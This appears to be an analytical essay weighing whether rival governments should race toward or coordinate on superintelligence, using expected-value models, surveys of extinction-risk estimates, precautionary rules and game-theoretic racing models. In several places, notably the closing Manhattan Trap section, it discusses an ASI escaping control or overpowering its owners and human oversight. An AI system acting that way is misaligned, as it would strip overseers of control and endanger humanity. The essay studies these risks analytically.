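Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives exist only if humanity, having survived ASI, also survives everything else for a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely have little reason to expect this. His *High risk, low reward* starts from a model in which every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

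v × (1 − r) / r.

Many people who worry about extinction put the risk of it at close to 20 percent per century. At 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries, compared with 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1 percent per century.

At a billion lives per century, four centuries contain 4 × 10⁹ lives, 2.5 million times fewer than 10¹⁶. If winning the race were worth 40 million lives, the break-even difference in extinction risk would rise from four in a billion to one percentage point. Pessimism about other dangers therefore makes racing easier to justify, because humanity has less future to lose.

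Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also disputes the word "small" in Bostrom's calculation. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk per century must fall to about two in a million. On this account, the seemingly trivial improvement is an enormous reduction in risk that must be sustained for a billion years, and people alive today can influence distant centuries far less than their own.

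Thorstad allows one exception. Surviving the present is worth a great deal if risk is high now but will soon drop for good, a hypothesis known as the time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will cause such a drop. He sets aside the possibility that AI will, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the other risks.

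Thorstad's critics reply that he needs to be very confident. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* assumes a 10 percent chance that humanity can reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10 percent chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Together these reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the starting figure is 10⁵². *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a related point about two economists' estimates. Nicholas Stern used an annual extinction risk of 0.1 percent, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. At 0.1 percent, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and at 0.01 percent about 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, most of which comes from the lower risk estimate.

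The arithmetic is right, but the stakes become astronomical again because an unlikely, enormous future dominates the average, much as in Pascal's mugging. The first reply also relies on very advanced AI to end the other risks. In that case, humanity would get the long future partly by building ASI safely, rather than by default.

### The same future on both sides of the scale

This is a problem peculiar to the argument about racing. A vast future makes extinction a vast loss, but a safe ASI might be what makes the future vast, and then winning is a vast gain. Score extinction as 0, and let V₀ be the value of the future if nobody builds ASI and V₁ its value after a safe win. D and W both start from the outcome in which nobody builds ASI, so D = V₀ and W = V₁ − V₀. If coordinating carries no risk, the threshold W / (W + D) becomes

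1 − V₀ / V₁.

The absolute size of the future has dropped out, and only the ratio between the two futures matters.

| What coordinating leads to | V₀ / V₁ | Racing is better if p_R is below |
|---|---|---|
| No ASI ever, and 10¹⁶ lives on Earth instead of 10⁵² in space | 10⁻³⁶ | almost 100% |
| A future half as good | 0.5 | 50% |
| A future nine-tenths as good | 0.9 | 10% |
| The same future, after a ten-year pause | 1 − 10⁻⁸ | 0.000001% |

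In the last row, V₀ is the value of a future in which nobody builds ASI yet, and any risk from building it later belongs in p_C. When later risk is counted this way, astronomical stakes give overwhelming support to a pause that makes ASI safer, but none to a permanent ban unless humanity could reach a comparable future without ASI. Citing 10⁵² future lives in support of a permanent ban therefore gives racers their best argument. The ratio also changes if winning the race determines whose values shape the future, as discussed in "Losing to a rival as a catastrophe of its own".

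An upper limit on value rules out astronomical losses, but it can also strengthen the case for holding back. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace. Intuitively, no future is so much better than this that we should accept a 99.9 percent chance of extinction for a 0.1 percent chance of getting it. Suppose that value can't exceed 100 and that humanity could reach 90 without ASI. Then the loss from extinction, D, is 90, and the gain from ASI, W, is at most 10. Racing is therefore wrong if the chance of extinction is above 10 percent, even if a future with ASI would contain vastly more people.

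A ceiling on value has some odd consequences, though. According to Beckstead and Thomas, it makes the importance of helping people here depend on how much good already exists elsewhere. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could be trivial because life went very well in a remote galaxy long ago. MacAskill and Assadi add that badness doesn't seem to have a limit, since a hell ten times as large is plausibly ten times as bad. If good has a ceiling but bad has no limit, even a minuscule chance of such a hell would make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

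Risk aversion can lead to the same place. In the risk-weighted theory that Beckstead and Thomas take from the philosopher Lara Buchak, a cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. One simple version squares the probability of doing better than the worst. Apply it to the earlier race with a prize of 10, a loss of 1,000 and a p_R of 0.5 percent, which has an ordinary expected value of +4.95. The risk-weighted value is

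−1,000 + 0.995² × 1,010 ≈ −0.07,

so a cautious person would narrowly decline to race. But extinction may not be the worst outcome. Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that a sufficiently risk-averse altruist might prefer extinction to survival, because survival leaves open futures full of suffering. Suppose survival has a 95 percent chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 5 percent chance of leading to one worth −1,000. Its expected value is +45, well above extinction at 0. Its risk-weighted value is −1,000 + 0.95² × 1,100 = −7.25, which is below it. Advocates of coordination who appeal to caution need some reason to think such futures very unlikely, or else a milder form of caution.

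### Futures between extinction and the best

MacAskill and Assadi mainly argue against maxipok. They accept that the long-term future matters enormously but deny that reducing existential risk is the only good way to improve it. In their example, governments could form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using bioweapons that could kill everyone. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5 percent less valuable for as long as it lasted. Under maxipok, governments should form the world government, even though this gives up 5 percent of the future's value to remove a 1 percent risk.

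They separate the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. For an action x and a baseline b, the change in expected value is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term measures the change in the chance of survival, and the second measures the change in how good survival is. Suppose racing, the baseline, gives a 90 percent chance of survival and a future worth 100 if we survive. An agreement raises the chance to 94 percent but requires so much surveillance that the future is permanently 5 percent worse. The first term is 0.04 × 100 = 4, and the second is 0.94 × (−5) = −4.7. The agreement therefore cuts the risk of extinction from 10 to 6 percent, but its expected value is 0.7 lower than that of racing.

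Maxipok would still be a good guide if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures divide this way, partly because groups with different values might split up the resources of space, which would produce every grade of outcome in between. Their objection doesn't clearly support racing. Their own examples of how to improve the future include international agreements that delay advanced AI, to give humanity more time to think before making irreversible choices, and arrangements that stop any one country or company from dominating. A race tends to work against both. In the example above, if the agreement made the future 1 percent better instead of 5 percent worse, the second term would add 0.94 to the agreement's advantage.

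### Ordinary probabilities and ordinary costs

Much of this debate concerns probabilities far smaller than the ones people usually give for ASI. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of large technology companies, nonetheless compared Yoshua Bengio's argument for precautions to Pascal's wager in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), after the two shared a stage in Montreal. Bengio had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions.

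Brennan's essay gives the standard answer to comparisons with Pascal's wager. Reasoning is Pascalian when it relies on a probability like one in a sextillion, and people who work on AI safety give figures of 10 percent, 20 percent or more. If a library gives away free ice cream one day a week and you can't remember which day, nobody would call it Pascal's wager to drop in and check. Brennan's own estimate of extinction within ten years is about 1 percent, roughly the chance that a person has red hair. This answer defends the moderate version of the argument but concedes Doctorow's point about the strong version, because "any chance at all" includes one in a sextillion. Doctorow doesn't believe that current methods will lead to intelligent machines, so the two disagree mainly about the probability.

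A reader who works in AI safety raised a better objection in reply to Brennan. Even if extinction is fairly likely, a typical person may be able to change its probability only by a tiny amount. For someone choosing a career, this brings back much of the Pascalian problem. The objection is much weaker for the governments and companies in the race, because there are few of them and each can change the outcome considerably.

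At ordinary probabilities, we don't need to count future generations either. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, applied to people alive today, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. To apply the same method to a race, suppose the US government values preventing one death at $10 million, roughly the figure its agencies use, and counts only its own 340 million people. D is then $3.4 quadrillion. Adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction has an expected cost of $3.4 trillion, so a victory worth $34 trillion, about a year of national output, justifies adding at most one percentage point. A government that expects more from ASI, including longer lives for its citizens, has a larger W and should accept more risk.

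Critics can still argue that the probability of extinction is extremely low. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes the habit of giving any unprecedented disaster at least a 1 percent chance. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and with 40 coins it is below one in a trillion, so very low probabilities can be reasonable in large systems. But the coins are independent and must all land heads, while extinction might need only one of several things to go wrong, in which case adding more routes to disaster raises the total probability. The example therefore doesn't show that the probability of extinction is tiny. If racing added only a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, the same cost-benefit method would value avoiding that risk at $3.4 million, and the US government could reasonably ignore it.

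## Deciding when the probability is disputed or unknown

A government has little reason to hold back if the risk of extinction is one in a billion, but strong reason if it is 10 percent. Informed people give estimates across most of that range, so some philosophers and scientists have looked for ways to make the decision with only a rough probability, or none.

### What surveys and tournaments have found

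The most widely quoted figure is 5 percent. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), a survey that received 2,778 replies from about 20,000 researchers contacted in October 2023. Most participants answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a question. In the basic version, they estimated how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version covered only disasters caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years.

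In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the organisers asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters about risks including human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, hardly changed either group's views.

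The newest forecasts date from May and June 2026. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. They answered once assuming that AI remains a capable assistant, and once assuming that by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

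| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | No deadline | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
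| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | Death of over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | Death of over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

Only the tournament figures are for extinction alone. The others also include outcomes with survivors, such as human disempowerment or a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of humanity, so they are upper limits on the chance of extinction.

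Individual estimates also vary widely around the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers to the basic question ran from 0 to 70 percent. For the tournament, a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that the range was from about one in a million to 37 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

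Kauk also asked 241 language models the basic question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. He thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes the published polls, so their similarity adds little evidence.

Some much larger numbers refer to events less severe than extinction. In Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if nobody takes further precautions. But they could count harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a large hurricane can cost that much.

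The heads of AI companies mostly give their figures in interviews. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* records that Dario Amodei has put a 10 to 25 percent chance on something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Sam Altman has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but that source quotes no number from him. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of doom from the computer scientist Yann LeCun (under 0.01 percent), Elon Musk (10 to 30 percent) and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (99.9 percent). It warns that these people don't all mean the same thing by doom. Some may mean extinction and others a permanent loss of control.

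Each of these numbers is an average over the futures the respondent considers possible, so none of them is p_R or p_C. Suppose a researcher expects a race with 80 percent probability and thinks p_R is 6 percent and p_C is 1 percent. She will answer 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 percent. A colleague who thinks the risk is 5 percent with or without coordination will give the same answer. The average also includes futures in which nobody builds ASI, so a superforecaster who says 0.38 percent and sees an even chance of ASI by 2100 implies a risk of 0.76 percent if somebody builds it.

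### How wording and selection affect the answers

Extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet researchers asked the narrower question, about loss of control, gave a median of 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question. Perhaps naming a route to disaster made it easier to imagine. The narrower question is closest to premise 2, so someone who wants a single number from this survey has to choose between 5 percent, which answers too broad a question, and 10 percent, which the wording may have inflated.

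Members of the public are much more sensitive to wording. In one test connected with the tournament, their median estimate of extinction risk from AI fell from 5 percent to one in 15 million when the question included examples of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers, who are used to numbers, may be less affected by this.

Analysts can also misread the answers. In an early survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average prediction was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

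Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent among people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. The researchers' mean answer to a nearly identical question was 16.2 percent. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think such fears are exaggerated are unlikely to attend either event.

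Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so the sample may overrepresent worried researchers. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and that a similar survey had a response rate of 4 percent. She also found the same 5 percent median among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

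That is good evidence that the headline figure did not come from people already committed to worrying about AI. But it means that many of the people who produced it had barely considered the question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Those in the 2023 survey who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities. Thinking about AI may have made them worried, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

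### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard all estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer uses records of similar cases, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids because physics relates the size of an impact to its frequency and effects, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they call estimates based on it "feelings dressed up as numbers".

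Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's good record isn't a reason to trust her estimate of extinction risk. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and a second is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second forecaster overrates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, but this has almost no effect on her score in the usual scoring systems, because such events hardly ever happen. With one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she is the worse forecaster.

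The tournament's results so far don't identify the better judges either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate. This shows that pessimists can understand the technology well, but it is weak evidence about whether the technology will kill anyone.

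Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People may go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and forecasting attracts people who worry about extinction. In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a common concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

A number can also gain authority as others reuse it, as with the 15 percent risk of catastrophe in the model by Roussel and colleagues. They cite the finding that 38 to 51 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an older survey that reported a 31 percent risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. They settle on 15 percent based on these figures but show no calculation, though they acknowledge that the underlying studies are very uncertain.

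Critics of the essay mostly accept that the numbers are rough. Grace replies that every policy on AI is already a bet on the future, and that the estimates of many well-informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends stating probabilities even for unique events, partly because numbers let others check who tends to be right. Such checks work for forecasts of AI progress, but not for the tiny probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Bengio would not base policy on the 5 percent figure alone, but he treats it as an important signal because experts have intuitions they can't fully explain.

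Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor promise to argue that they would in a later instalment. Until then, the essay's case against such estimates means that advocates of coordination can't rely on 5 percent and racers can't rely on 0.38 percent.

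How much this matters depends on D. In the earlier example, with a loss of 1,000, racing is better only if p_R is below about 1 percent. The experts' 3 percent is above that threshold and the superforecasters' 0.76 percent is below it, so the two groups should disagree about racing. If the loss is 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent and both groups should reject racing. A decision-maker doesn't need an accurate probability if every credible estimate is on the same side of the threshold.

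### Why "not zero" is not enough

Some advocates try to avoid the dispute by saying only that the probability is not zero. Almost everyone, including LeCun, can accept this because hardly any event has a probability of exactly zero. But p_C is above zero too, so this is no reason to prefer either option.

The phrase seems persuasive because people tend to hear "not zero" as "a few percent", much like the 1 percent minimum that *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes. The paper also notes that past scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down before producing anything like superintelligence. That is a reason to doubt that ASI will arrive, but someone racing to build it can't use this argument, because the case for racing assumes that ASI is possible.

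### Maximin and precaution

Maximin, the simplest rule that uses no probabilities, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Racing could end in extinction, so if the worst outcome of coordinating is a world without ASI, maximin favours coordinating whatever p_R is.

Followed everywhere, the rule would make normal life impossible. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that a person who used it could never cross a street, and would refuse a good job in another city because the plane there might crash. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

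- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote against restricting AI, but if they are right, the choice about ASI meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on who is choosing. Bengio thinks it would be worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later to control the risks, but a patient who will die before then cares a great deal about the delay. The requirement that outcomes be realistic still depends on a judgment of probability, since somebody has to decide that extinction by ASI is realistic and extinction by treaty is not.

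The third condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires the cautious option to be acceptable even at its worst. A failed agreement could also end in extinction, so both options have the same worst outcome and maximin can't choose between them. Some racers would also consider domination by a rival power an unacceptable outcome of holding back. Gardiner's conditions are therefore met only if the parties can make an agreement so secure that its failure isn't a realistic possibility.

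The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this kind of objection to precaution in general. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulating and failing to regulate both carry risks. He still recommended a margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate reliably, much as people buy insurance against fire. But he said regulators should consider its cost and any catastrophe that the precaution itself might cause.

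Sunstein's principle fits the laboratory employees' request for tools to slow AI research better than it fits a permanent ban. Methods for checking whether a rival has really slowed down are inexpensive compared with a ban, and they leave governments free to slow down or continue. The principle gives less guidance about expensive precautions, because a government needs at least a rough estimate of the probability of extinction to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

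Bengio takes a precautionary view and puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. Because nobody currently knows how to make an ASI behave as its developers intend, and the stakes are enormous, he wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor think those who call for restrictions must justify their probabilities. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If the evidence is too weak to prove either safety or danger, whoever has the burden of proof loses. The dispute is then partly about the limits of state power, so better forecasts wouldn't settle it.

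Bengio writes that if the world had perfectly solved coordination, everyone could apply the precautionary principle and avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI. Since it hasn't, he wants countries to invest in safety and try for treaties, but he doesn't claim that the precautionary principle requires one country to stop while another continues. He also fears that governments will give more weight to the danger of a rival's supremacy than to the danger of extinction, because centuries of war have made the first danger familiar.

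### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb and several co-authors made a different case for precaution in 2014, in a paper about genetically modified crops. Most losses are recoverable, so a society can take many small gambles and expect to come out ahead. Ruin is permanent, and a small chance of it grows each time the gamble is repeated. If every gamble has an independent probability p of ruin, the probability of ruin within n gambles is

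1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a 1 percent risk of ruin is taken 100 times, the chance of ruin at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With more repetitions, that chance approaches certainty, however small the risk is each time. Taleb and his co-authors therefore reject cost-benefit analysis for dangers that could spread everywhere and destroy everything, though they keep it for harm that stays local. They can apply this rule without knowing the exact probability, but only if the gamble is repeated without limit.

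If the first ASI is safe and powerful enough to prevent dangerous ones, humanity takes the risk only once, and the total stays at 1 percent. Humanity takes the risk repeatedly if several companies build ASI independently, or if each new generation could escape control. Five developers, each with an independent risk of 1 percent, create a combined risk of 4.9 percent.

The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant and that each gamble is independent. If developers learn enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, starting from 1 percent, the total never reaches 2 percent. The risks may also be linked. If the 1 percent reflects doubt about whether a particular method of controlling ASI works at all, then the method either fails the first time or works every time, and 100 systems are no more dangerous than one. The ruin argument is strongest when many developers use different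 methods and nobody learns much from near misses, which describes a hurried and secretive race better than a slow one.

The risk of waiting also accumulates over time. If a treaty has a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year, the chance of a breakdown within 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If a breakdown leads to a race with a 10 percent risk of extinction, this adds about 3.3 percentage points to p_C. A temporary agreement has fewer years in which to break down than a permanent ban.

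### Acceptable-risk thresholds

Engineers usually set a limit on risk rather than demand zero risk or rely on a full calculation of expected value. American regulators use a benchmark of one chance in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core. In aviation, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Limits like these allow progress, unlike the ruin argument, and they give a developer something definite to prove.

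The best-known limit on acceptable risk to all humanity comes from the Manhattan Project. Some of its physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion might set off a reaction that burned up the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had been greater than about three in a million. By her account, calculations put the chance slightly lower and the work continued. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, later insisted that they had found the reaction to be impossible and that no such probability existed. Although Compton was racing against Nazi Germany, he wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity.

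In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate an equivalent figure, the Compton constant, for the probability that humans lose control of an ASI. His own calculation gave about 90 percent. Companies would have to publish their reasoning, and a shared method might help rivals agree on a limit. But Compton's colleagues could rely on nuclear physics, and there is no comparable theory for predicting what an ASI would do. Until one exists, a Compton constant is mostly a judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to it.

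A strict limit can be useful even when the estimates are poor. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is more than 1,000 times higher than Compton's limit of three in a million, and the researchers' 5 percent is more than 16,000 times higher. Under that limit, both groups should refuse to go ahead, despite their disagreement over the exact figure. Only people near the bottom of the tournament's range, at about one in a million, would approve.

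However, anyone who proposes a limit implicitly takes a position on D. If the alternative to racing is perfectly safe, a limit of three in a million maximises expected value only when extinction is about 333,000 times as bad as winning is good.

A fixed limit also fails when every option exceeds it. If racing carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and coordinating carries a 6 percent risk, Compton's limit rules out both, even though the parties have to choose one. Regulators of reactors and aircraft don't face this problem, because they can refuse a licence and keep the plant closed or the aircraft on the ground. A government that refuses to license ASI can't stop its rivals from building it. A more useful limit for governments would apply to the risk that racing adds, p_R − p_C, but applying it requires an estimate of how much an agreement would reduce the danger.

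## How racing and coordinating change the chance of extinction

According to premise 3, racing carries the risk of extinction and coordinating avoids or lowers it. That is true of an agreement that works perfectly, but rivals can only try for one, and p_C is the probability of extinction if they try.

### What p_C contains

If an attempt to coordinate fails, somebody still builds superintelligence in a hurry. If it succeeds, superintelligence arrives later, after more safety work, and should carry a smaller risk of extinction. In the meantime, humanity faces other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, that an earlier superintelligence might have prevented. We can ignore dangers that are equally likely whether or not the parties race, since they don't affect the comparison.

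Let f be the chance that the attempt fails, h the risk from the hurried project that follows, and r the risk if the attempt succeeds. Then

p_C = f × h + (1 − f) × r.

To try this with invented numbers, suppose p_R is 10 percent, f is 30 percent and h is 15 percent. Let r be 2 percent, of which 1.5 points come from the later ASI and 0.5 points from other dangers during the wait. Then

p_C = 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.5% + 1.4% = 5.9%,

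and coordinating is safer. But if the chance of failure is 80 percent,

p_C = 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 2% = 12% + 0.4% = 12.4%,

and someone who cares only about avoiding extinction should race. The answer changes when the chance of failure passes about 62 percent.

These results depend on the assumption that a race after a failed agreement is more dangerous than a race now. It could be, because a party that breaks an agreement will probably do so in secret, and the others may find out late and have to rush. But safety work done while the agreement held might make the later race less dangerous. The last column below shows the results if the later race is exactly as risky as a race now.

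| Chance that the attempt fails | p_C if the later race carries a 15% risk | p_C if it carries a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 12.4% | 8.4% |

p_C never exceeds 10 percent in the last column, however likely the agreement is to fail. So someone who defends racing because of the danger of extinction can't just point out that agreements often fail. They also have to show that a failed agreement leaves the world in more danger than no agreement would, or that waiting is itself very dangerous.

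### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than skipping precautions in determining who wins.

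Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Taking a rival's place as winner is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team wins, which happens one time in n. The teams are in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them gains by changing its own choice, when the benefit equals the cost:

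(ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = μ / (e × n).

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose a level of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80 percent of the time.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

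| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 0.02 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 33% | 19% | 9% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 1% | 67% |

When teams know their own or each other's capabilities, the race is more dangerous because they can tell when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer safety precautions because it will seldom win and so will seldom face the consequences. If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't adjust its precautions to its position, and in the table's two-team case it plays safe.

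However, when enmity is low, and especially when skill counts for little, teams that know everybody's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, as in the column for e = 0.02. Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger either. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, having more teams makes a weak and reckless one less likely to win.

The model supports premise 3, since an agreement could merge teams, reduce enmity or commit everyone to a higher safety level than competition allows. But it fits badly with premise 1, the claim that extinction is far worse than winning is good. If winning is worth 10, losing (L) is worth −10 and extinction is worth −1,000, then e is 20/1,010, or about 0.02, on the model's scale, where success is worth 1 and disaster 0. Rivals who accept premise 1 therefore have little reason to gamble, and the risk with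 two teams is between 0 and 9 percent instead of between 0 and 42. A race is most dangerous when the racers fear losing about as much as they fear extinction, or when they underestimate the risk they are taking. The model leaves out the second case, because its teams know exactly how safe their systems are.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to ASI is self-defeating under the same assumptions a government would need to justify racing. These are that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. To be decisive, the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrents.

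They argue that the first danger this creates is war. A nuclear power that is about to lose its deterrent has reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories while it still can, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of limiting the war. In one war game about AI races, the states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. A racer could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand the significance of ASI, but then they wouldn't be racing it. It could try to hide the project, but the amount of construction and electricity required would make that hard. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but in a race that close, nobody would have a large enough lead to slow down and work on safety.

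The leader in a race loses its advantage if a rival can steal its work, as the Soviet Union stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. But if the leader's security is good enough to prevent theft, the rival has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of ASI, but they argue that the military assumption makes losing control more likely and its consequences worse. A system able to overpower every army could overpower its owner's army too. If its abilities grow suddenly, methods of control that worked on weaker systems may stop working before anyone can invent new ones. Racing also adds pressure to move researchers from work on control to work on capabilities.

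Even a controlled ASI would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A secret, hurried project would leave little room for public oversight, so a country that raced to defend liberal democracy might lose it at home.

Of these dangers, only loss of control directly raises p_R as defined here. A war or a dictatorship could be terrible without ending humanity. Someone who expects the military benefits of AI to arrive gradually can also reject much of the argument, but then loses the main reason to hurry.

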